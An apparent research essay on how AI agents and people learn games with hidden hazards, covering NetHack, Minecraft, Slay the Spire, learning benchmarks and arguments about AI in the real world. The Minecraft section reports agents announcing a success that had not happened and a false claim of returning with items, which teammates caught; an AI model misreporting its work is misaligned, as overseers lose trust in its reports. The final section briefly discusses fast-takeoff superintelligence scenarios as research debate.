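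This is evidence that a model can build up some know-how in eight practice playthroughs without strategic advice. But it helped that the agent had the rules, met the main danger constantly, and could start again after a bad playthrough. Taking notes would be less useful against a danger that appeared only once in a hundred games.

Epoch has also tried to make agents explore more widely. In a new harness, a head agent can play by itself or delegate to up to four others, with up to four games running at once. None of them can start a scored playthrough until all practice is over. Four agents could test four decks in the time one agent needs to test one, if the head agent gives them different decks and collects what they learn. If they are copies of one model and favour the same deck, they may repeat one another's mistakes.

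Choosing an obscure game is one way to limit what a model already knows from training. Epoch instead compared Slay the Spire, which came out nearly a decade ago, with its 2026 sequel, which models know less about (Ou and Chen, 2026, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 17 per cent of games at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra also came closer there to top human players, who win an estimated 85 per cent of games in the original and 95 per cent in the sequel. Its skill therefore does not seem to come only from advice about the original game, although some of that advice probably still applies to the sequel. A program can also do without advice if it can lose often enough. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, describes one that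 started with almost no knowledge of the original game and, after about 13.8 million practice games, won 90 out of 100 with one character at the hardest setting.

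## NetHack and Minecraft when death can be undone

The Slay the Spire program lost millions of practice games, but it had only one life in each test game. The software-testing company Antithesis has a system for beating NetHack that can undo a death by returning to an earlier moment in the same game, then try something else.

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that this system finds a path to victory within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of starting worlds. In the worlds where it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes. These figures come from Antithesis, which sells the software that produced them.

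### How the search works

Antithesis built its system to find bugs. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds random inputs to another program to try to make it fail. When the founders planned the company, one wanted a general testing tool and the other wanted a fuzzer clever enough to beat NetHack, and they gradually realised they were talking about the same thing. A win in NetHack is like a well-hidden bug because both take a long and unlikely series of inputs to reach.

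The system runs the game inside a *deterministic hypervisor*, software that controls everything the game receives, including its random numbers. Antithesis' *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* describes this as running a program in a "controllable, rewindable way". emptysqua.re's *how long must i test*, by an Antithesis customer, adds that the fuzzer is coverage-guided, meaning it favours inputs that make the program run new parts of its code.

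Grieser (2026), in *My quest to see all of Tetris*, explains how the company searches console games:

1. The system starts from a known moment in the game and tries a short series of random button presses.
2. It reads certain values from the game's memory to measure what happened.
3. If the result looks useful for reaching the goal, it remembers that moment.
4. It chooses where to go next and repeats the process.

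To return to a given moment, the system can load the nearest earlier saved copy and replay the inputs that followed, so it doesn't have to store a full copy of every moment. A typical test of a console game runs 32 instances of the game at once.

Returning to a saved position greatly reduces the number of tries needed to win. Suppose a winning game contains 50 dangerous moments, and random play survives each half the time. A player who starts again after every death would need about a million billion games on average to get through all 50. A search that can save its position after each success would need about two tries per moment, or 100 in all.

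The advantage shrinks if the harm is delayed. If the search saves its position just after the character has eaten a rotten corpse, most attempts from that position will end in death. The search then needs a position saved before the meal. If it has one, it can change that one action and keep everything else the same. Wills could not test nardoo this way, because he was weaker each time he changed his diet.

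### A winning path or a way to play

Grieser explains that when Antithesis says it has beaten a game, it normally means it has found a series of inputs that wins. The company does not build "a robot that knows how to play the game". A player in a new world needs a *policy*, a way of choosing what to do in whatever situation comes up.

A winning path can include moves that would be foolish for a player who could not go back. The character might attack a monster that nearly always kills it, because the search has found the one sequence of moves in which the monster keeps missing. The same keystrokes would probably be fatal in another game, with different levels and random numbers. SWAGGINZZZ's rehearsed moves worked on a public server only because the bot had practised on an exact copy of the game.

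The two success rates can therefore differ widely. A player who wins 1 per cent of games has a 99 per cent chance of winning at least once in 500 independent tries, but only a 1 per cent chance of winning the first. Antithesis's figure of nearly 80 per cent is the share of worlds in which the search found a win, however often the character died along the way. The win Kenny reported for GPT-6 Astra is much closer to a test of first-attempt survival. Astra needed three games, but it could not return to an earlier point in any of them.

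In Castlevania, a console game about a vampire hunter, players normally have to manage their health and items. Antithesis ignored both and found that its search played better when it preserved every point of health. People have to learn how to recover because they can't count on never getting hurt, but the search can avoid learning this by discarding the attempts in which the character is hurt.

A record of what killed the character in those discarded attempts, and of what happened when the search changed one action, would be excellent material for a guide. Giving a player one life in a new world would test whether they had learned from the guide.

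### The know-how behind the search

Random inputs and the ability to go back were not enough to beat NetHack. Ryan started working on the game in 2020, six years before Antithesis announced its result. Wilson, Antithesis's chief executive, writes that the company learned the importance and limits of code coverage from NetHack, and that AI has no chance in the game without extra rewards for curiosity. Grieser's Tetris search also got stuck for a time, at level 160 of 255.

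People had to specify what these searches should look for. In the console games, they chose which values to read from memory and which results counted as interesting. For NetHack, Ryan and colleagues describe a more flexible approach, in which the user writes a partial description of a task and the search works out the rest. They report that capable AI agents using this approach can beat the game in 30 seconds.

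A partial description might tell the character to fetch the amulet and leave the search to find a way past each monster. Writing it takes some knowledge of NetHack, and an AI agent has probably learned a good deal about the game in training, so the system is not learning from scratch. Know-how can supply the outline of a plan, and retries can make up for what the plan leaves out. Running the same descriptions without letting the search return to earlier points in the game would show how much of the success depends on each.

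### Four agents in Minecraft

Minecraft players cannot normally rewind the game, but death sets them back much less than in NetHack. A player who dies drops what they were carrying and returns to their bed, while the world stays as they left it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes how four Google DeepMind agents won the game by killing the Ender Dragon.

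Each agent controlled one character by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots, and reading the text that came back. The instructions gave the team its goal but no strategy. The agents had to build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, collect materials there, and make twelve Eyes of Ender. The eyes open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

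The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had written 2,783 programs, and its four characters had died 605 times, on average about once every 11 minutes each. At list prices, the players' use of the model cost about $520.

Monsters caused most of the deaths, and the dragon alone caused 69. One character burned to death while carrying twelve portions of the powder needed for the eyes, and another drowned with all twelve finished eyes. The agents also died on purpose, jumping into the void around the End to get home quickly, as human players sometimes do. Once, all four jumped within six minutes so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the stuck dragon.

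The team could tolerate these deaths because most of its progress survived them. Its portals and chests stayed where they were. To defeat the dragon, the agents had to destroy ten crystals that kept restoring its health, and the crystals an agent had destroyed stayed destroyed after it died. In this respect, the world was rather like the saved positions in Antithesis's search.

Teammates also reduced the losses from dying. When the agent carrying the eyes drowned, it and another agent told a third exactly where the dropped items were and when the game would delete them. The third agent collected all twelve eyes with two and a half minutes to spare.

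### Lessons in chat, memory and code

The agents had general instructions to record what they learned in a shared memory so that they would not meet the same obstacle twice. They also exchanged 229 chat messages before the win. After a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed some dropped items, one agent posted a rule for the team. Two minutes later, another posted the cause and a fix.

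The agents wrote three rules for the End: never wait on the platform where they arrived, approach the dragon only while it was perched, and leave the End to reset the dragon if it got stuck. These rules came partly from information hidden from human players. Mineflayer let the agents read the dragon's internal state, including the number of the phase that controlled its behaviour, and see blocks behind solid rock.

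The agents put some lessons into code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs from all four agents. Another function kept a character afloat in water. Like the helper programs Astra wrote for NetHack, these functions saved the agents from having to remember each lesson.

Shared reports can also spread mistakes, but the agents caught at least two. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent's character burned to death, and one second later the agent claimed to be returning with twelve portions of powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

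### What the agents already knew

According to Faldor and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon had extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training. The team had diamonds within two hours. Scientific American reported that DreamerV3, which learned Minecraft from scratch, took about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. The magazine also quoted a researcher who called the Ender Dragon an even bigger target for AI.

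The agents could also search the web, but there is no sign that they did so for the game. None of their programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and the agents didn't mention one in their chat.

Even so, the team was slow to deal with the crystals. It opened the portal to the End about 13 hours in, but no agent pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon until about 21 hours in. Destroying them is standard advice for this fight, so the model had very likely seen it in training. This may be another example of the gap between knowing and doing that BALROG found in NetHack. The agents may also have seen no way to get up to the crystals without a pickaxe, since they stand on tall pillars. The same agent that raised the problem worked out that they could climb by stacking dirt, punch the crystal and dig their way down by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals in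 under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

Two other projects had already reported killing the dragon. In one, an agent using Claude Opus 5 had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other project used a known starting world and the Peaceful setting. The Gemini team received no task-specific tools beyond the standard library.

### Did any one danger become less deadly?

An agent can write down a rule about a danger without having learned to survive it. A fall in deaths from that danger would be better evidence. Faldor and colleagues report the total deaths from each cause and when the agents died, but not how deaths from any one cause changed during the run, so we cannot tell from their results whether any danger became less deadly.

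The win shows that the agents learned to kill the dragon, but not that they learned to survive it. The agent that struck the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left. During the nearly 14-hour fight in the End, the dragon killed a team member about every 12 minutes on average.

A fair comparison would also use deaths per hour spent near the danger, because deaths from Ghasts would fall once the agents left the Nether, even if they had learned nothing about Ghasts. The researchers logged every death and the output of every program, so it may be possible to calculate this rate.

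The high death count may reflect the rules as much as the agents' ability. Dying had few consequences and was sometimes useful, so the agents had little reason to be careful. Running the same team in Minecraft's Hardcore mode, where death is permanent, would test whether it could survive when it had to. The test would also be harder because Hardcore monsters do more damage than those on the Easy setting the team used.

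### The chest and the Creeper

A single accident in Minecraft can be a serious setback even if it does not end the game. In September 2026, the AI-testing company Vals AI ran GPT-6 Astra in the game for 141 hours. IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a semi-automatic farm for the monsters that drop the powder's raw material and collected three of the pearls needed for the eyes. Astra then put its rare items in a wooden chest beside its bed.

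A Creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed, so Astra would no longer return there after dying. Astra discovered the loss only later, according to Vals AI's record, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

For several hours afterwards, Astra mostly grew potatoes. It kept reminding itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest, and it mistook sugar cane for a Creeper. News reports compared this behavior to human despair, and IT之家 adds that researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Repeated warnings about danger in the text Astra was reading may simply have made safe, repetitive work look like the best choice.

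Astra's new rule was also only partly right. Carrying valuables protects them from an explosion at the camp but puts them at risk whenever the character dies. The Gemini team had earlier kept 15 pearls in a shared chest, but it nearly lost all twelve eyes because one agent was carrying them. Astra's accident was evidence that an exposed chest is dangerous, not that carrying everything is safer. A protected chest, or several chests in different places, might have been better than either.

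The loss was not final, because the world was still there and Astra had already shown that it could collect the items. To win, it would have had to return to dangerous places and take the same risks again. The Gemini team kept doing this after hundreds of deaths, but it had four members, a different model and a different harness, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

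A player with a saved game could have gone back to before the explosion, moved the chest and carried on. If that player had later killed the dragon, the winning path would not have included the mistake.

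## How people learn hazardous games, alone and from others

People also lose nearly all their games of NetHack, although they can read the wiki whenever they like. An AI agent's early death is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people would do with the same help, background knowledge and number of lives.

### How often people win NetHack

*Dungeons and Data* covers about 1.5 million games of NetHack that 48,454 people played on one public server between 2009 and 2020. The players won 1.46 per cent of these games. The win rate was much lower on the NetHack Scoreboard, which pools records from many servers. In April 2025 it listed 40,941 wins in 9,154,365 games, or about 0.45 per cent.

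Part of the difference may come from games that nobody seriously played. Some people quit a game at once if they don't like what they start with. Hardfought's *The November Nethack Tournament* counts these games separately as "scummed". In 2022 they made up 14,144 of the tournament's 22,526 games. Players won 311 games, which is 1.4 per cent of the total but 3.7 per cent of those that weren't scummed. *Dungeons and Data* left out trivial games, but the Scoreboard's total may include them.

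The median public-server game in *Dungeons and Data* scored 836 points, and anything below 2,000 counts as a beginner's score in NetHack. AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that never came close to winning, would have ranked in the top 15 per cent of these players by average score. Players reached Gehennom, the underworld below the castle, in only 2.06 per cent of games, but they won about seven in ten of those.

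The best players win most of their games. vapidave (2010), in *Marvin. I hate Marvin*, quotes a win rate of 81.4 per cent for one player, and NetHackWiki's *Notable players* lists another with 61 wins in a row. Even someone who won 95 per cent of games would have only about a 4 per cent chance of winning all of any particular 61 games. A player who knows enough can evidently avoid almost everything that kills beginners, so bad luck is not the main reason average win rates are so low.

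None of these figures shows how well people learn NetHack from scratch, because the servers do not record what players have read.

### Winning without spoilers

NetHack players call a text that reveals how the game works a *spoiler*, and a player who avoids such texts *unspoiled*. The official Guidebook and the hints inside the game usually don't count as spoilers. In *possibility of winning unspoiled (spoily)*, an online discussion from about 2005, David Justiss described playing unspoiled for about three years. He reached Medusa's level but never crossed the water around her island. He guessed that winning would have taken him seven to nine years, and that he would almost certainly have given up first.

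Justiss listed what he had failed to notice, including that casting spells makes a character hungry. He also thought he would never have worked out why a *bag of holding*, a magic bag, exploded when he put an unidentified wand into it. Another player, Boudewijn Waijers, replied that it must be possible to win without reading spoilers because the Oracle sells all the critical information, though he doubted that anyone had done it.

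In *NJAFAP*, Nodine (2010) reported doing so. NetHackWiki links to a newsgroup post, apparently this one, as the first well-documented case. Nodine needed roughly 1,700 games over four years and three months. He could undo mistakes in about 200 of them and played another 170 in wizard mode, a test mode that gives the player special powers, which leaves about 1,330 ordinary games. Over that many games, a player has a 95 per cent chance of dying at least once from a hazard that kills in one game in 440.

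At first Nodine learned slowly. He identified potions by drinking them and almost never got past level 10. He then tried digging straight down with one archaeologist after another, until a shark killed the sixteenth. The turning point came when he read how to make holy water in a fortune cookie, one of the game's sources of hints. He began to play more cautiously, his characters lived longer, and he picked up new survival habits faster. By the end, he learned a precaution for the next game from every death. He kept a chart of item prices from one game to the next and used wizard mode to test things that might have killed an ordinary character.

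He also picked up false beliefs. One promising character drowned because Nodine was sure that levitating protected it from eels. In the winning game, a mysterious force kept sending him back down the dungeon as he tried to leave with the amulet. He lit a magic candelabrum to prevent this and thought that it worked. After he announced his win, another player told him that the candelabrum had no such effect and he had been lucky. If he had written a guide that day, he would have included this useless step, and his win would have made it seem sound.

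Nodine had some help with the win. He played a Valkyrie on the advice of a friend who had read spoilers. His winning character also found the remains of two of his earlier characters, which the game had preserved along with some very useful equipment.

Other unspoiled players may have won without anyone hearing about it. Nodine pointed out that a player with even less outside information would have had no contact with other NetHack players, and so nobody to tell. He found it much harder to stay unspoiled long enough than to work out how to win.

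Reading seems to help people win sooner, though the evidence is anecdotal. *YAFAP* is by a player who discovered NetHack in September 2024 through an online question about which corpses are safe to eat. The player won in early 2026 with a dwarven Valkyrie, the same kind of character GPT-6 Astra used. According to NetHackWiki's *Ascension*, fewer players now claim to have gone decades without winning, because spoilers have become easy to find online. But Kenny's years of defeats show that a guide doesn't guarantee a quick win.

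### Taking familiar meanings away

Even a player who has been told nothing about a game knows that sharks bite and keys open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. Touching the monster, landing on a spike or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start.

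The researchers then changed how things looked but kept the layout and rules the same. They recruited 120 people for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not say what the goal was. Players had up to 30 minutes. The last column of the table shows the average number of deaths divided by the average time.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Deaths per minute |
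|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

In the version with misleading pictures, the monster and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, while the ladder looked like fire. The hardest version also disguised the platforms and ladders and made similar things look different. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay to encourage them to finish. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

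Players received no messages from one another, so the pictures were their only warnings. Together, the familiar clues prevented about 37 deaths per player. But people died at nearly the same rate in the original and hardest versions, about twice a minute, so the extra deaths in the hardest version came mostly from wandering around for longer. With plain blocks, the death rate rose from 1.8 to 2.6 a minute, so recognising spikes probably helped too.

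To check whether the altered games were simply harder for anyone to make sense of visually, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program on altered versions of a smaller game. The program did about as well without recognisable pictures, obvious objects or obvious platforms, because it had no knowledge of things like ladders and monsters to begin with. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, taking nearly twice as many steps. It needed about four million actions to finish the unaltered small game, which people finished in about 3,000.

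Prior knowledge can also hold people back. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Two lives and a message

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) studied what people can pass on in writing. The study placed 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten games made of coloured blocks, with two lives per game. They then wrote a message for the next person in the chain, who read it before playing and could edit it before handing it on. Everyone's bonus depended partly on how well their successor did.

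The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before, so the eighth completed ten or eleven more than the first. Over the same period, the typical message grew from two sentences to six.

Most sentences described how the blocks behaved or what to do. Those that mentioned winning or losing were more often about losing and appeared mostly in the first generation's messages. Some warned of immediate death, such as "You die if you touch one of the moving squares". Others warned of mistakes that could not be undone, such as pushing a block into a corner, where it would stay stuck. This is a small-scale version of the "walking dead" problem in the Infocom games. Advice on strategy came later in the chains, after earlier messages had described the basic dangers.

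Tessler and colleagues measured levels won instead of deaths avoided, but a comparison with people who played alone with unlimited lives gives some idea of how the messages affected deaths. In most games, the solitary players reached the same level as the chains and used roughly the same number of lives. The messages therefore spread the deaths across eight people without reducing the total. The eighth player could benefit from up to 14 lives that others had already used.

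Written messages also helped chains recover from weak players. Sometimes one person completed a whole game and the next failed its first level. The message usually still reached the person after that, who could often complete the game again.

However, every participant could write a message after dying. Tessler and colleagues note that the results might be quite different if people had to survive to pass anything on.

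### What a warning saves

The most direct evidence on deaths comes from *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), which tested 120 people on ten games of the same kind. One group of 40 learned only by playing, another also read advice from an earlier human player, and the third also read advice from a computer model. Each person played five of the games and had 15 lives to complete the four levels of each.

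Of the messages people wrote, 88 per cent described how the game worked, 74 per cent described ways to lose and 64 per cent described how to win. About 11 per cent contained a mistake. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, people and models who received a warning about a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. These reductions in deaths may overstate the general effect, since they cover only four games and messages with a good warning may also have been more helpful in other ways.

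A saving of about two attempts is small, but little more can be saved in these games, because a warning about a danger that kills at once prevents only about one death. Written advice can save far more attempts in a game like NetHack, which has many separate hazards, some with delayed effects.

The computer model in the study shows how a learner might combine advice with experience. It considers many possible sets of rules for the game, which the researchers call theories, and judges each by the formula

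P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

Here T is a theory, E is the model's gameplay so far, and L is the advice. P(T) is higher for simpler theories. P(E | T) measures how well the theory predicts that gameplay, which the model estimates by simulating the game under the theory's rules. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the theory would have written that advice, which the language model Llama 3.1 70B estimates.

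Suppose the model starts with a 50 per cent probability that yellow blocks are deadly. It then receives the message "avoid yellow", which a writer who believed yellow was deadly would be nine times as likely to write as one who believed it was harmless. The model's probability that yellow is deadly rises to 90 per cent before it has touched any blocks.

The same reasoning explains why a false warning can last. A player who avoids a block because of the warning never finds out that it is harmless. In one of the games, a person and a computer model both read that harmless green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched one in the first three lives, whereas other players touched them about five times on average. Avoiding the blocks would have saved lives if they had been deadly, and neither player could find out whether they were without touching one.

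The model learned at least as quickly as people. Without advice, it completed all ten games within ten lives, while the median person completed nine. A standard reinforcement-learning program completed no levels in ten lives. Llama 3.1 70B, playing on its own, completed no levels in seven of the ten games and at most one in each of the others. Advice did not significantly improve its results.

### Comparing people and agents fairly

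People do badly at dangerous games when they have neither a guide nor familiar clues. Nodine needed well over a thousand lives to win NetHack, even with hints, a test mode and a lifetime's knowledge of the world. Dubey's players died about twelve times as often when the familiar clues were removed. An agent that dies early in an unfamiliar game without a guide is therefore failing at something people also find hard.

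How quickly a player improves is more revealing. The people in the two message-passing experiments and the skilled players in Mars, the altered version of Crafter, learned a lot from a few deaths. Most AI agents of that time did not. The gap has since narrowed, at least for games whose dangers are common and immediate. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and GPT-6 Astra now needs fewer actions than most people to learn the coloured-square games in ARC-AGI-3.

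There is hardly any evidence of how people learn about rare or delayed dangers, apart from the accounts of a few persistent NetHack players. None of the three experiments required people to discover a hazard that kills once in a hundred lives. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench tested people under conditions similar to the agents', but there seems to be no comparable experiment with newcomers to NetHack. Such an experiment would give one group the wiki and another only the Guidebook, with the same number of games for each.

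Even then, neither group would closely match a language model. In 2024, GPT-4o could answer questions about rotten food and the staircase without any experience of the game. The closest human equivalent would be someone who had studied the wiki but never played. Having a few such people play five games each would show whether the gap between knowing and doing is specific to language models or also occurs in people who have only read about a dangerous place.

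## Whether results in games carry over to survival in the world

Several writers have used the story of the lost explorers to predict what very intelligent machines could do. They argue from history and anthropology, but results from games may seem to support them. The inference from games would go like this:

1. AI agents do badly in games with hidden hazards unless they have a guide.
2. They do badly because they lack know-how, and not because they reason poorly.
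3. Real environments are like these games in this respect.
4. A far more capable AI would therefore also need know-how inherited from others.

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) expects a machine that relies on processing power alone to be much less formidable than people fear. He rejects what he calls the "Martian model", after the film *The Martian*, whose hero copes with a hostile planet by applying science to every problem. On that model, people can live almost anywhere because of their general intelligence, so a more intelligent machine should do better still. Levy cites the cases of Franklin's crew and of the nardoo against this view.

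Henrich made the same point about AI to the writer Richard Hanania. People assume a machine as smart as a human could do everything humans can, he said, but humans can do these things only because many linked minds have accumulated ideas and tools. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that some explorers' camels escaped in Australia and did well there. Camels genetically inherit the ability to smell water from a mile away and detoxify much of what they eat, whereas people have to learn the equivalent from one another.

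But a machine might succeed in some way that neither people nor camels do. Levy accepts this, noting that humans may outcompete birds without learning to fly, and he does not consider his argument decisive.

### What the agents lacked

Most agents tested before 2026 did badly without a guide, and many did badly with one. It is less clear whether the newest models do badly without a guide. GPT-6 Astra learned the coloured-square games of ARC-AGI-3 without one, but mistakes in those games do little harm. Nobody appears to have tested a leading model of late 2026 on rare or delayed hazards that it had not read about in training and could not look up.

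Lack of know-how only partly explains why agents fail. In the most heavily altered Crafter world where researchers supplied the true rules, GPT-4 recovered only about half of what it had lost. GPT-4o knew that rotten food was dangerous in NetHack and ate it anyway. These agents also lacked the ability to apply what they knew, and that ability might improve without a better guide.

In July 2026, Epoch AI gave another explanation for the models' failure to improve at Earthborne Rangers. It took the results as evidence that "AI systems remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of situations their training covered. Epoch thought that focused training would probably improve the models' results at this and similar games, and that AI companies had not made it a priority.

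That description was out of date within three months. By October, Epoch AI had found several models gaining from practice. The explanation may still be correct, because a company could have trained its newer models on many unfamiliar games, or on long tasks that require careful notes, making Earthborne Rangers more similar to what they had practised. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies now spend billions of dollars on training data.

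Either way, the improvement did not depend on a guide to this game. Part of what the agents lacked in July was a general ability to learn from experience. If training on a wide range of tasks can teach that ability, the ability should also help agents in real places the training did not cover.

### Twelve hours of feedback

The best measurements of this ability outside games come from *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test that the Chinese company ByteDance published in July. It has 134 tasks, including 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software and eight games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. The researchers wanted to test learning because training data lacks some of the local know-how that a modern workplace needs, such as private records, internal tools and the trial and error behind a published result.

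An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can experiment in its own workspace any number of times and submit its work to a separate program, which grades it against hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The researchers track the agent's best score so far, so a bad attempt never lowers the result.

| Model | All tasks, after 2 hours | All tasks, after 12 hours | Games, after 12 hours |
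|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 16.9 |

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's progress closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β].

Here S(t) is the score after time t, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the curve is. If β were 1 and an agent got halfway in two hours, it would be two-thirds of the way after four hours and 80 per cent after eight, and each further doubling of the time would add less.

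Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by supposing that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve related parts. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The curve describes only the average, and scores on single tasks often stayed level for a long time and then jumped. The researchers also warn that the formula may fail for tasks with strong bottlenecks. A hazard that stops all progress until the agent learns a particular fact would be such a bottleneck.

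To compare generations of models, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally poor, averaging 6.9 points. They defined learning speed as the points a model gained in two hours. It rose about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models shows it doubling about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, so the faster learning did not come only from making more attempts.

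Matching the first attempts removes some of the effect of prior knowledge, but probably not all of it. Two models may make equally poor first attempts at analysing a signal, but the one that knows more about signal processing may still make better use of the feedback. The trend also covers less than a year and only 18 tasks.

Another experiment tested whether agents were learning or just getting lucky after enough tries. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 continuous hours or in six separate two-hour attempts, with no memory carried between them. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so remembering earlier work added about seven points more than extra tries alone.

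Six days earlier, Epoch AI had reported that the same two leading models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not improve at Earthborne Rangers. The results probably differ because of the feedback. An agent in *EdgeBench* can change one thing, submit its work and see whether the score went up. In Earthborne Rangers, luck and hundreds of other decisions obscure the effect of any one change. Feedback about hidden hazards also tends to come late and be hard to separate from the effects of luck and other decisions.

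Failure also has very minor consequences in *EdgeBench*. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The other 197 did no harm beyond using up time. If each of those had carried a 1 per cent risk of permanently ending the run, the agent would have had a 14 per cent chance of getting through them all. The test is good evidence that models can learn things they were not trained on, but much weaker evidence about learning when mistakes are fatal.

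### Testing manioc without eating it

The claim that real environments resemble these games has a serious weakness, because the real world obeys chemistry and physics that people already understand. An AI that knew what cyanide does could measure it in manioc, without waiting for someone to fall ill from a badly prepared batch.

The AI could have someone prepare one full batch by the Tukanoan recipe and several others that each leave out a different step. It would then compare the amount of cyanide in each batch with the amount a person can safely eat every day for years. The work would take about a week instead of decades.

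A chemical test helps because it measures the cause of the harm instead of the harm itself. The cyanide is in the food on the first day, so a test can detect it then, even if the paralysis comes a decade later. Testing can also find some rare hazards, such as a toxin in one mushroom in a hundred, without anyone having to eat the mushrooms.

Science does not help a player in this way with a game's invented rules. Nothing in biology or physics implies that a lizard's corpse will stay fresh forever or that a staircase will end the game. NetHack's designers could have decided otherwise, so a player has to read the rule, find a hint or learn it by triggering it. Failing in NetHack may therefore make an agent look less able to survive in the real world than it is.

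Henrich's account of where such recipes come from is compatible with this objection. He told Patel that a household that processed its manioc more thoroughly would have been healthier and had more children, and that neighbours would then have copied its habits, perhaps including the recipe. If the benefit was small, this could take a thousand years. The process is slow because it depends on differences in people's health, and because people often do not try alternatives. When anthropologists asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania how their bows would perform if made from other woods, the hunters couldn't answer, because they had only ever made bows the way they had been taught. Henrich points out that once a technique works well, almost any change makes it worse. This is a good reason not to experiment with food the family is going to eat, but it doesn't rule out testing a spare batch.

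Nardoo would be harder to test. Its enzyme destroys a vitamin, so a search for common poisons might find nothing. Nobody had discovered vitamins by 1861, so Wills could not have tested for the loss of one. An AI today could think of the enzyme, but largely because researchers have already studied the harm it does.

Testing also takes equipment. An AI that could only talk to Burke and Wills by radio might have suspected that the nardoo was harming them, but it would have had no way to test it. Its most useful advice would probably have been to make peace with the Yandruwandha.

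Chemistry is also knowledge passed down from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) count scientific institutions among those through which cultural evolution helps groups think better than their members could alone. Even the safe limit for cyanide depends on evidence from people or animals that were exposed to too much of it. An AI that tested manioc would be using what others had learned, often through serious harm. But that knowledge applies to any plant, and the AI would not need to know how the Tukanoans prepare this one. With enough general science and a laboratory, newcomers sometimes might not need local know-how, although the case of the lost explorers was supposed to show that they do.

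### How far thinking can go

Some writers expect strong reasoning to need very little evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued this in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, in which the world's scientists work together to decode a transmission from space. According to the *SEQ RERUN* summary, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still wasted most of it, and a large enough team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

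In a response to the story, the blogger titotal quotes its boldest claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Yudkowsky adds that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. That qualification matters for anyone facing a hidden hazard. Thinking of a missing nutrient would have helped Wills, but he would still have had to find out whether that was the problem.

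*Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario that Yudkowsky in particular used to advocate, in which one small team's program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months. That would leave little time for slow experiments in the outside world, so the program would have to get most of its advantage from thinking.

*Limits to Learning*, an online forum essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, argues that this cannot work in most fields. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. The program could play any number of games against itself because the rules of Go are completely known. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the world, so a machine trying something new there would have to collect its own data and would almost certainly fail first.

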